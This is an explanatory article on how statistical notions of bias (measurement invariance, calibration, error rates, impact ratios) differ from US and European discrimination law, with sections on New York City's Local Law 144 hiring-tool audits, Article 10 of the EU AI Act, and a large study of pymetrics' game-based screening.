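# Statistical bias and legal discrimination in audits of AI systems

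## What statisticians call bias and what courts call discrimination

A bias audit of an AI system compares how the system scores or sorts people from different groups. Employers use AI systems to rank job applicants, prisons to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend, and hospitals to pick patients for extra care. Auditors borrow their standards from statistics, particularly psychometrics (the study of how well tests measure people), and from discrimination law, which forbids certain unequal decisions about jobs, housing, credit and public services.

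Statistics and law share much of their vocabulary, and writers on AI often switch between the two without saying so. Statisticians call a score biased when it is systematically wrong for one group, for example too low for people who would do well. Courts find discrimination when someone with a legal duty treats people worse because of a trait named in a statute, or applies a rule that disadvantages people with that trait more than others and cannot justify the rule. A credit model that underrates people who work night shifts is biased but may well be lawful. A strength test that measures strength perfectly can still be unlawful if it screens out women from a job that hardly needs strength.

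### Traits, scores and outcomes

Psychometricians treat a test score as an imperfect sign of something nobody can observe directly, such as arithmetic ability or extraversion. They call this hidden quantity a latent trait. Measurement invariance holds when people with the same true level of the trait get the same distribution of scores whatever their group:

P(score | true trait, group) = P(score | true trait)

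Measurement invariance requires more than equal averages, since the scores must also be equally noisy in each group. The psychometrician William Meredith published this definition in 1993. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) restate it in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, which argues against giving personality and intelligence tests to language models. They write that when invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the trait itself differs between the groups.

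Since the trait is hidden, researchers look for failures in the pattern of answers to individual questions. The usual model for question *i* is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢ·ξ + εᵢ

where Xᵢ is the mark on the question, ξ the person's true trait and εᵢ random noise. The intercept αᵢ is the mark someone with ξ = 0 would get on average, and the loading λᵢ is how strongly the mark tracks the trait. Researchers estimate both numbers separately for each group and compare them. If the intercept is 0.4 points lower in one group, its members lose 0.4 points on that question at every level of ability. If the loading is lower, the question is a weaker signal of ability in that group. A difference of either sort is differential item functioning, or DIF: a single question or scoring criterion behaves differently for equally able people from different groups. An arithmetic problem about baseball scores might do this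 to people who never watched baseball. Two such questions can also cancel each other out, so that the total looks even-handed while neither question is.

The method needs several answers or marks per person. A hiring model that turns a résumé into one number supplies nothing of the kind, and auditors then usually fall back on something they can see, namely what happened to people afterwards. Calibration within groups holds when, among people given the same score, the predicted outcome occurs equally often in every group:

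P(outcome | score, group) = P(outcome | score)

The records contain both the score and the outcome, so anyone who has them can check this. It is a different property from invariance, and a score can have one without the other.

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a job, and 500 of the A applicants and 350 of the B applicants can do it. The base rate, here the share of each group that can do the job, is 50% for A and 35% for B. The employer is choosing between two screening tools, a practical test and a score that a model computes from résumés.

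| Applicants | Practical test, group A | Practical test, group B | Résumé score, group A | Résumé score, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able, pass | 400 | 280 | 400 | 200 |
| Able, fail | 100 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
| Not able, pass | 100 | 130 | 100 | 50 |
| Not able, fail | 400 | 520 | 400 | 600 |

The practical test is measurement invariant because it passes 80% of able applicants and 20% of the others in both groups. But it is not calibrated, because 80% of the A applicants who pass can do the job (400 of 500), compared with 68% of the B applicants who pass (280 of 410). Group B had fewer able applicants, so a larger share of its passes went to people who cannot do the job.

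The résumé score, by contrast, is calibrated but violates invariance. In both groups, 80% of those who pass can do the job, as can 20% of those who fail. But the score passes 80% of the able A applicants and only 57% of the able B applicants (200 of 350), so two equally able people have different chances of passing because of their group.

Bayes' rule shows where the difference comes from:

P(able | pass) = P(pass | able) × P(able) / P(pass)

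Invariance requires that able people have the same probability of passing, P(pass | able), in every group. Calibration requires that people who pass have the same probability of being able, P(able | pass), in every group. Bayes' rule relates these two probabilities through the base rate, P(able), so when the base rate differs across groups, equalizing one probability will generally make the other unequal.

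Error rates measure mistakes among people whose outcome is known. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the score flags, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses. Here, being flagged means passing. For the practical test, both rates are 20% in both groups. For the résumé score, both rates are 20% in group A, but in group B the false positive rate is 8% and the false negative rate is 43%. When base rates differ, an imperfect score cannot be calibrated and also have equal error rates. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) lists equal error rates, or "equalized odds", among the definitions on which research into fair algorithms began. Another is statistical parity, which requires only that the model give positive predictions to every group at the same rate.

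The example is unrealistic in one respect, because its table sorts people by whether they can do the job, which no employer knows for certain. An employer has a criterion, the recorded outcome that a model is trained on or checked against, such as a supervisor's rating after a year, and it lacks even that for people it turned away. Calibration and error rates are only as good as this record. Suppose that group B really had 500 able applicants, as group A did, and that the employer took everyone on for a trial, but supervisors gave good ratings to only 350 of the 500. If the rows were relabeled "rated good" and "rated poor", every figure for the résumé score could stay the same. The calibration check would come out perfect even though 150 capable people had been rated poor. The Stanford AI Lab's guide to disparate impact for machine-learning researchers gives real-world examples: data in which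 women who deserved promotion did not get it, or in which police arrested people who had committed no crime.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in US law

The main American statute on job discrimination, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Lawyers call the traits listed in such a statute protected characteristics. Separate statutes cover age and disability, and others cover housing and credit. There are two main ways to show a violation of Title VII.

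Disparate treatment means treating someone worse "because of" a protected characteristic. Since 1991 it has been enough that the characteristic was a motivating factor, even if the employer had other reasons too. Few employers admit to such a motive, so courts allow claimants to build the case by inference. A companion guide from the Stanford AI Lab describes the steps. The claimant presents enough evidence to make discrimination plausible, the employer offers another explanation, and the claimant then tries to show that this explanation is a pretext. Often the evidence is a comparison between "similarly situated" people. If an employer fires a Black worker accused of theft but only suspends white workers accused of the same thing, the employer will need to explain the difference. Statistics can support such a claim but will not normally prove one person's case on their own.

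Leaving a characteristic such as race or sex out of a model's inputs does not rule out discrimination, because the model can often reconstruct it from the rest of the data.

Disparate impact requires no motive. It concerns a neutral practice that falls harder on a protected group, and the statute lays out the proof in three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group. An imbalance in the workforce as a whole will not do. If the claimant can show that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, though, the whole process may count as one practice, which could matter for a model whose workings nobody can take apart.
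2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Employers usually do this through validation, meaning evidence that a test measures or predicts what the job requires.
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the claimant can win by pointing to an alternative practice that would serve the employer's purpose with less impact, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

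The Stanford guide illustrates the same sequence with a school, under the related statute on federally funded programmes. The school sends every late pupil to the principal's office for the rest of the period. Asian American pupils live farther away and depend on a bus that often arrives after the bell, so they miss more teaching than others. The school has legitimate aims, punctuality and fewer interruptions. The policy is still unlawful if the school could achieve them equally well by aligning the bus and class schedules.

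Business necessity is a defence to disparate impact only. An employer who intentionally discriminates cannot plead it.

How large must a disparity be? The statute gives no number. The best-known one comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978), or Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, issued jointly with other agencies, and which the Office of Legal Counsel (2026) at the Justice Department has since declared unconstitutional. The guidelines, which use the term "adverse impact", compare selection rates:

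impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

Under the four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio of pass rates below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but not a higher ratio. In the example above, the résumé score passes 50% of group A and 25% of group B, a ratio of 0.5. The practical test passes 50% and 41%, a ratio of 0.82, which is just above the threshold.

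The rule bends in both directions. A gap smaller than one-fifth may still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. The rule itself does not fix a formula for significance. A common choice is to divide the gap between two selection rates by the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce:

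z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, p is the rate for both groups together, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. By convention, statisticians treat a z above about 2 as unlikely to be due to chance.

For the practical test, z is about 4. The ratio passes the four-fifths rule, but chance would produce a gap that wide less than once in 10,000 tries. If an employer with ten applicants from each group hires five from one and three from the other, the ratio is 0.6, which clearly fails the rule, but z is only 0.9 and the gap could easily be luck. Ferrara makes the same point about fairness audits in general, arguing that comparing a single ratio with a fixed threshold gives false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. The problem gets worse when auditors split people by race, sex and age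 at once, because each group shrinks. The federal appeals courts are split on whether a small disparity that is certainly real should count, according to Tobia's *Disparate Statistics*, which also stresses that statistical evidence matters at all three steps of a disparate-impact case.

The guidelines also differ from the statistical tests in focusing on the "bottom line". If the selection process as a whole shows no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually expect the employer to examine its components. This enforcement policy does not change what a claimant may argue in court, but an employer who follows it can leave a question with strong DIF in place for years.

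The other concerns repairs. An employer who learned that the résumé score misses able B applicants might want to lower the pass mark for group B. An employer who cared more about calibration might want to raise group B's pass mark on the practical test. If the groups are races or sexes, Title VII forbids both changes, even though a statistician might consider them natural corrections, because it prohibits adjusting scores or using different cutoffs based on a protected characteristic.

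### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European law has a similar pair of ideas, but the similarity misleads people about the details. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) sets out the British version. Direct discrimination, the counterpart of disparate treatment, is less favourable treatment of a person because of a protected characteristic. The claimant compares the treatment with that of a real or hypothetical person without the characteristic, and shows that it would not have happened "but for" the characteristic. The claimant does not have to show intent, so a bank that charges women more because its model uses applicants' sex cannot defend itself by saying it meant no harm.

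Indirect discrimination is the British and EU counterpart of disparate impact. Under section 19 of Britain's *Equality Act 2010*, it occurs when someone applies a "provision, criterion or practice" to everybody, the practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, the claimant suffers that disadvantage, and the person applying the practice cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Lawyers call this showing objective justification, and EU directives require a legitimate aim pursued by appropriate and necessary means. In Title VII cases the claimant must identify a less discriminatory alternative, whereas in Britain the defendant must show that the practice is proportionate. A British court that knows of a less discriminatory way to achieve the same aim is unlikely to find the practice proportionate.

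Sargeant and Magnusson describe EU law as resting on broadly the same principles as British law, since case law in the two systems developed side by side while Britain was a member. Neither system has a four-fifths rule, and British courts have deliberately avoided numerical thresholds. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell found in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that EU judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how bad the harm is and which statistics to admit, if they use statistics at all. How much disparity is too much depends partly on whether the affected group is a minority and whether the disadvantage continues an older injustice.

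Wachter and her co-authors defend this flexibility and conclude from it that no existing metric can replace the legal test. But they also warn that without a common standard, a company can pick whichever fairness metric makes its system look best. To prevent this, they propose a baseline statistic they call conditional demographic disparity. It shows whether a group makes up a larger share of the people rejected than of the people accepted, among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as applicants for the same kind of post. Courts would then start from the same kind of evidence each time but remain free to decide what it means.

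### What a claim needs that a statistic does not

Anyone with group labels can compute an impact ratio or a calibration curve for any two groups. A discrimination lawsuit requires more, starting with a trait that the law protects. British law protects nine: race, sex, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, age, disability, religion or belief, being married or in a civil partnership, and being pregnant or a new mother. Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of a lender whose model rejects an applicant for using an Android phone instead of an iPhone. The phone is a proxy for income and may reveal little about the applicant's own risk of default. Taken alone, this is lawful in Britain because poverty is not a protected characteristic. Enforcement rules can cover even fewer traits than the law they enforce. The 1978 guidelines do not cover age or disability, though American law protects both.

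The decision must also be of a kind that the law covers. No one can sue over being refused a friendship because of race, for example. Title VII covers hiring, firing, pay, training and other terms of work, with some exceptions. An employer may require a particular religion, sex or national origin, but not a particular race, where it is a genuine qualification reasonably necessary to the business.

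Legal discrimination also requires someone to hold responsible. Title VII covers employers, employment agencies and labour organisations, but not employers with fewer than 15 employees. Statisticians can measure a disparity without identifying a responsible party, even when it arises from a hundred firms' separate decisions or from a dataset that nobody in particular controls.

Last, the disparity must lack a justification. The legal and statistical vocabularies come closest here, because the justification offered is often the statistical claim that the groups really do differ and the model only reflects the difference. Sargeant and Magnusson divide a model's disparity into a part that reflects true differences in risk and a part that comes from the model's own estimation error. They argue that the law may tolerate the true differences, as when British insurers price by age, but that estimation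 error which disadvantages a protected group exposes the modeller to liability. The division is attractive but hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, nobody ever observes the true risk, much as psychometricians never observe the latent trait they try to measure.

A legal claim of discrimination can also exist without a disparity between groups. An applicant whom an employer rejects because of her religion has a case of disparate treatment even if the employer hires people of that religion at a higher rate than anyone else.

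| Notion | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement invariance | Scores of people with the same true trait, across groups | Base rates; whether the score predicts anything useful |
| Differential item functioning | Marks on one question or criterion, among equally able people | The total score, in which differences may cancel out |
| Calibration within groups | How often the outcome occurs among people with the same score | How many able people the score misses; errors in the criterion |
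| Error rates | Wrong flags among people without the outcome, and misses among people with it | What a given score means for the person who has it; errors in the criterion |
| Impact ratio (four-fifths rule) | Selection rates of two groups | Qualifications; sample size |
| Disparate treatment, direct discrimination | One person's treatment with that of a similar person without the protected characteristic | Accuracy of the score; traits the statute leaves out |
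| Disparate impact, indirect discrimination | A practice's effect on a protected group with its effect on others, and then the practice with its justification | Motive; harm to groups the statute leaves out |

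## New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's audit rule for hiring software relies on the impact ratio alone. Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in late 2021, forbids employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, the law was the first in any jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing them on July 5, 2023.

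### Which tools and which auditors

The law covers software that produces a score, ranking, tag or recommendation about someone who has applied for a job or is up for promotion. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a computer must have determined at least some of the inputs or their weights, so a checklist that a recruiter wrote by hand is not covered. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, which DCWP takes to mean that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that weighs a software score equally with an interview, and never lets the score overrule the interviewer, does not need an audit.

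New York City requires an audit even for tools that only decide who gets an interview. It does not require one for software that searches a résumé bank for people to approach, because those people have not applied for a job.

An auditor cannot have helped build or sell the tool, work for the employer or the vendor, or hold a significant financial interest in either. Anyone else capable of impartial judgment can do the audit, and DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors, according to its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). A vendor can commission one audit for all its customers, pooling their data even if they hire for different jobs. An employer may rely on that audit if the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool, but the legal duty stays with the employer. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners,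 found wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor and reported that some auditors struggled to get the data they needed.

### What the auditor calculates

For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each category. DCWP illustrates this with invented data on a résumé screener. The screener selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.979. White applicants have the highest selection rate of any racial or ethnic group, at 52%. Black applicants have a rate of 44% and an impact ratio of 0.84.

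The auditor then repeats the calculation for every combination of sex and race or ethnicity. This is a strength of the rule, because a tool can treat women and Black applicants well on average and still reject most Black women. But the groups quickly become small. The lowest ratio in DCWP's example is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selects 7 out of 17. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rule lets an auditor omit the ratio for a category with less than 2% of the data if the summary justifies the omission and still gives the group's size and selection rate.

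Some tools score applicants without selecting any of them. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each category's "scoring rate", the share of its members who score above the median. A category's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest category's scoring rate.

An impact ratio based on the median doesn't reflect how far above the median people score. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups. In group A, half score 90 and half score 40. In group B, half score 60 and half score 40. The median of all 200 scores is 50, half of each group scores above it, and the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews the 50 highest scorers, it will interview nobody from group B.

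An earlier draft of the rule compared average scores, which would have caught this case (65 against 50, a ratio of 0.77) but would miss others. If half of group A scored 90 and half scored 10 while everyone in group B scored 50, the averages would be equal, yet the top 50 would again all come from A. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argued in *Local Law 144* (2023) that neither averages nor medians can reliably detect bias, because neither reflects the whole distribution of scores. Their employer, the London firm Holistic AI, had also warned in a January 2023 comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* that the median could be misleading when scores cluster around two values. DCWP kept the median in the final rule that April.

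The categories come from the report on workforce composition that large employers file with the federal government. They cover sex and race or ethnicity but, like the 1978 guidelines, leave out age and disability, which the city's Human Rights Law protects. A tool could reject every applicant over 50 and every applicant who uses a screen reader, and its audit could still show a ratio of 1.0 in each category. Auditors must also leave out people whose sex or race the employer does not know, reporting only how many there were, and may not infer the missing information from names or other data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list demographic inclusiveness and data reliability among the problems they encountered while building software to run these audits.

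Before using the tool, the employer must post an online summary that gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, and each category's number of applicants, rate and impact ratio. It must keep the summary online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

The rule's formulas follow the 1978 federal guidelines, but the rule does not adopt their four-fifths threshold or set any other pass mark. DCWP says the law requires no particular action in response to the results. In another of the agency's invented examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". White applicants get a ratio of 0.58, and the 12 Asian women get 0.33. Under Local Law 144, an employer could post those figures and keep using the tool. It might still be breaking other laws, and DCWP sends discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The rule also does not require validation, so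 the auditor need not check whether "culture fit" is relevant to the job.

### Two tools that the ratio misjudges

Two hypothetical tools each screen 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. The uneven tool recommends the same number of people from each group but is much better at spotting qualified people in group A than in group B. The error-free tool recommends exactly the qualified applicants, fewer of whom are in group B.

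| | Uneven tool, group A | Uneven tool, group B | Error-free tool, group A | Error-free tool, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 500 | 500 | 350 |
| Recommended | 400 | 400 | 500 | 350 |
| Recommended and qualified | 360 | 240 | 500 | 350 |
| Share of qualified people found | 72% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of recommended people who are qualified | 90% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
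| Impact ratio | 1.00 (both groups) | 1.00 (both groups) | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The uneven tool gets a perfect audit result, yet it misses 260 qualified people in group B and 140 in group A, so a qualified applicant from B is nearly twice as likely to be passed over by mistake. This is a failure of measurement invariance, which could easily arise if the tool learned what a good résumé looks like mostly from people in group A. For group B, the tool does only a little better than random selection, which would find qualified people half the time.

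The harm may appear later, at the interview stage. If interviewers recognize every qualified person the tool sends them and the employer hires them all, it will hire 360 people from A and 240 from B. The ratio at that stage is 0.67, and anyone who also reads the tool's audit would probably blame the interviewers. A disparate-impact claim against the tool's recommendations would be hard to establish at the first step, because the tool recommends both groups at the same rate.

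The error-free tool would pass any check for calibration or error rates. It is also measurement invariant, since every qualified person passes and every unqualified person fails, whatever their group. But its published ratio is 0.70, below the four-fifths threshold. To reach 0.80, the employer would have to reject 63 qualified people from group A or accept 50 unqualified people from group B. If the groups were races or sexes, the employer could not lawfully do either by setting different cutoffs for each group.

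The 0.70 ratio could still indicate unlawful discrimination, because a tool can apply a badly chosen standard without error. If "qualified" means having a degree the job does not need, the ratio would be the only figure in the table to raise suspicion.

The ratio also depends on who applies. Suppose the employer changes its advertisement and 300 unqualified people from group B no longer apply. The error-free tool still recommends the same 350 people, but now out of 700 applicants, so the ratio rises from 0.70 to 1.0. Advertising more widely in group B could lower the ratio.

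A rule meant to catch the uneven tool would need some information about qualifications. Finding the qualified applicants the tool missed is hard because employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done. But employers can see how the people the tool recommended did in interviews or on the job, and that alone would reveal the gap between 90% and 60%. Such a check would inherit any bias in the interviewers' or supervisors' judgments, but it would take little extra work because the records often already exist.

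### How employers and the city have complied

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (under 5%) and notices to applicants from 13. These figures do not show how many employers were breaking the law. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool "substantially" assists their decisions, and an employer that posts nothing may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool does not count, or may be ignoring the law. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell which explanation applies.

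Nearly all the audits that the investigators found reported ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring tools in New York treat groups evenly, because employers with bad results have reason not to publish them. The investigators suspected this, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. A poor ratio on a public website could serve as evidence in a discrimination suit, so a company's lawyers might advise that breaking Local Law 144 is safer than publishing. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, which is little deterrent if nobody checks for compliance. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 116 public audits from July 2023 to November 2024, and the same caution applies to larger collections like this one, because their averages describe only the employers who were willing to publish.

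For its first two years, enforcement depended mostly on complaints. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then DCWP's commissioner, told the City Council that few had come in. She also said that the agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for that lack of expertise, and she promised to continue an "education-first approach" (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

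In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP received two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline (2026). The comptroller's staff found one likely reason for the low number when they posed as members of the public and called 311, the city's help line. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 311 misrouted 75% of the test calls, which never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Applicants may also never learn that a tool screened them out, so they would not know to complain.

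The comptroller's staff also rechecked DCWP's review of 32 companies. DCWP had found one problem, but the auditors found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted results. The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers that had published audits. The potential violations were therefore among companies that had at least tried to comply publicly, and the sample provides no information about companies that posted nothing.

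DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints and closer review of bias audits. But it declined to look into why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations on its own initiative, or to fully investigate the violations the comptroller had found. These refusals matter more than the promises because the law's weakness is employers who disclose nothing.

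The agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and to inventory their automated hiring tools. Better enforcement would make more ratios public, but the ratios would still leave out the same information.

### The four-fifths rule as a measure of fairness

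Much of the software that developers use to test models for fairness includes a metric called "disparate impact", which is the impact ratio, often with 0.8 as the pass mark. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact*, object that this treats one part of a legal process as the whole. The software turns a threshold meant to prompt enforcement agencies to look closer into a standard that a model should meet, and a developer may reasonably think that a model scoring 0.81 is lawful and one scoring 0.79 is not. The metric also omits the questions about job relatedness and alternatives, where courts spend most of their effort.

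Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, extend the criticism to every test that compares only selection rates, including those with better statistics than the four-fifths rule. They worry more about using such a test as a target during development than about using it to examine a tool afterward. Once a developer trains a model to reach a ratio, the ratio stops being independent evidence about the model and becomes easier to game. For example, the uneven tool, which evaluates group B's résumés poorly, could still reach 1.0 if its developer tuned it to recommend 400 people from each group, and the published ratio would not reveal the problem.

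Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) describe a related problem in *D-hacking*. A company that builds many versions of a model can pick the one that looks fairest on a particular sample, but that version may be no fairer than the others when used on real applicants. This can happen without bad faith. The name, short for "discrimination-hacking", comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until something looks statistically significant.

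A company may need to test only a few versions of a tool to get a ratio of 0.8 or above by chance. Suppose every version would, in the long run, select 40% of group A and 30% of group B, a true ratio of 0.75. In a test with 200 people from each group, the measured ratio will be 0.8 or above about a third of the time. If the company tests five versions on separate samples of this size, there is a roughly 85% chance that at least one will reach 0.8. Versions tested on the same sample will tend to succeed or fail together, so testing more of them raises that chance by less.

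Local Law 144 prescribes the formula, which prevents people from choosing a metric for its favorable results, a practice Wachter and her co-authors warn about. But it leaves plenty of choice about the data. An employer may limit its historical records to one region or period as long as the summary explains why. DCWP has set no requirements for test data and no standard for a "statistically significant" audit, leaving that to the auditor.

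Prescribing a metric has other advantages, and critics weaken their case if they ignore them. The impact ratio requires only a count of who applied and who got through. It does not rely on supervisors' ratings or other records of who was "qualified", so prejudice in those records cannot hide a disparity, as it can in a calibration check. Anyone can check the published figures with a calculator, and a reporter or union can compare them from year to year. A more refined metric would leave more to the auditor's judgment and give outsiders less to check. These are good reasons to keep publishing the ratio as a prompt for questions, but they give little support to the claim that a tool with a good ratio is fair.

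European law's case-by-case approach suggests a different objection to thresholds, that they ignore how long a disparity lasts. *Seymour-Smith*, a case the European Court of Justice decided in 1999, concerned a British rule that workers could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, a ratio of 0.89, well above four-fifths. The court thought that those figures did not, on their face, show a considerable difference, but it added that a smaller disparity could be enough if it persisted and stayed fairly constant over a long period. The House of Lords later found that the gap had persisted and had put women at a disadvantage, though the government could justify it. The rule would have passed an annual audit with a cutoff of 0.8 every year.

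Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell have this sort of judgment in mind when they say that fairness cannot be automated. Writing one threshold into software leaves a developer to choose how much disparity is too much and which people to compare, and the developer may not realize that this is a choice. The objection is strongest against rules that treat the number as settling whether a tool discriminates. New York's rule does not treat it that way, so on this point its lack of a pass mark looks less like an oversight.

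### The bias examination in Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not prescribe a ratio. It classes systems for recruiting and selecting workers as "high-risk" and places most of the duties on the provider, the company that develops the system, whereas New York places them on the employer. Article 10 requires providers to examine the data used to train, validate and test such systems for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Providers must also take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce any biases they find, and the data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used.

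The bias examination required by the EU AI Act covers more grounds than New York's audit. EU law forbids employers to discriminate by age, disability, religion and sexual orientation as well as by sex and race, so providers must check for bias on all these grounds. They must also look for bias that could harm fundamental rights, which is a broader category because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bans discrimination on any ground "such as" those it lists, including social origin and property. The Act allows providers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards, whereas a New York auditor may not infer anyone's race.

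This approach is promising for the uneven tool, because a provider that checked whether group B was properly represented in its training data would be examining the most likely cause of the problem. The Act's separate transparency rules also require a system's instructions to describe, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. For the error-free tool, Article 10 imposes no automatic requirement, and the provider has to judge whether a lower selection rate for group B is likely to amount to prohibited discrimination.

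Providers must document the metrics they use to measure potentially discriminatory effects, but their freedom to choose those metrics allows metric shopping, which a prescribed formula prevents. Most providers of hiring systems will assess their own compliance, with no independent auditor. Regulators can demand the documentation, but rejected applicants have no table of results to look up. In New York, they can look one up if the employer has posted it.

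Nobody can yet say how providers will use this discretion. Article 10 was due to apply to hiring systems from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed it to December 2, 2027, through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus.

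## The pymetrics hiring games and four million applications

New York City lets a vendor of hiring software pool the data of all its customers in a single audit. Pooling can determine the audit's result, as it did for pymetrics, which screens job applicants with online games. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained pymetrics' records of 4,197,168 applications, which 3,372,132 people submitted between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions, ranging from warehouse work to financial analysis, at 156 employers, mostly large companies. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not block or change their findings. Its owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial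 disparities’*.

### How the games become a recommendation

Applicants play 12 or 16 short games, 12 of which are the same for every job. The games are supposed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and altruism. One gauges risk-taking with balloons that can pop. Nobody wins or loses, and the software records how people play.

For each job, pymetrics has at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role play the same games. It then trains a model to distinguish their play from that of a comparison group drawn from its database of past players. The model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 or more means "recommend" and a lower score means "do not recommend", although some employers see finer grades. On average, 41.8% of applications end in "do not recommend". Bommasani and colleagues treat this as a rejection, because the average position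 drew 2,404 applications and recruiters could not have read them all.

The model scores applicants on how closely they resemble the employer's current staff. The employer helps choose which employees serve as the model's examples, so any prejudice in its view of who performs well can enter the model. The comparison group may also contain many people who would have been good at the job.

Pymetrics does not use race or sex as model inputs, and it runs a four-fifths test on each model before deploying it. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, checked the code for this test in an audit that pymetrics funded. The test uses a sample of past players, typically more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each demographic group. If the impact ratio for any group falls below 0.8, pymetrics retrains the model or abandons it. The auditors concluded that the test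 worked as the company described. They did not examine pymetrics' claim that it continues to test its models on real applicants after deployment.

A model can pass such a test and still have a ratio below 0.8 in use. The guidelines' ratio is calculated from the people who apply, and the applicants for an analyst's job at a particular bank are not a balanced sample from a database.

### One ratio for everyone, or one for each job

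Bommasani and colleagues first pooled all the applications from people who had stated their race. Every group's ratio was well above 0.8, in line with what pymetrics's own researchers had published. They then calculated the ratios separately for each position. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant (z of at least 1.96).

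| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) |

Hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms, so these counts include a correction designed to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Without it, the count for Black applicants would be 136 positions, or 17.6%. A regulator investigating one employer might reasonably skip the correction, because it would be testing only a few positions.

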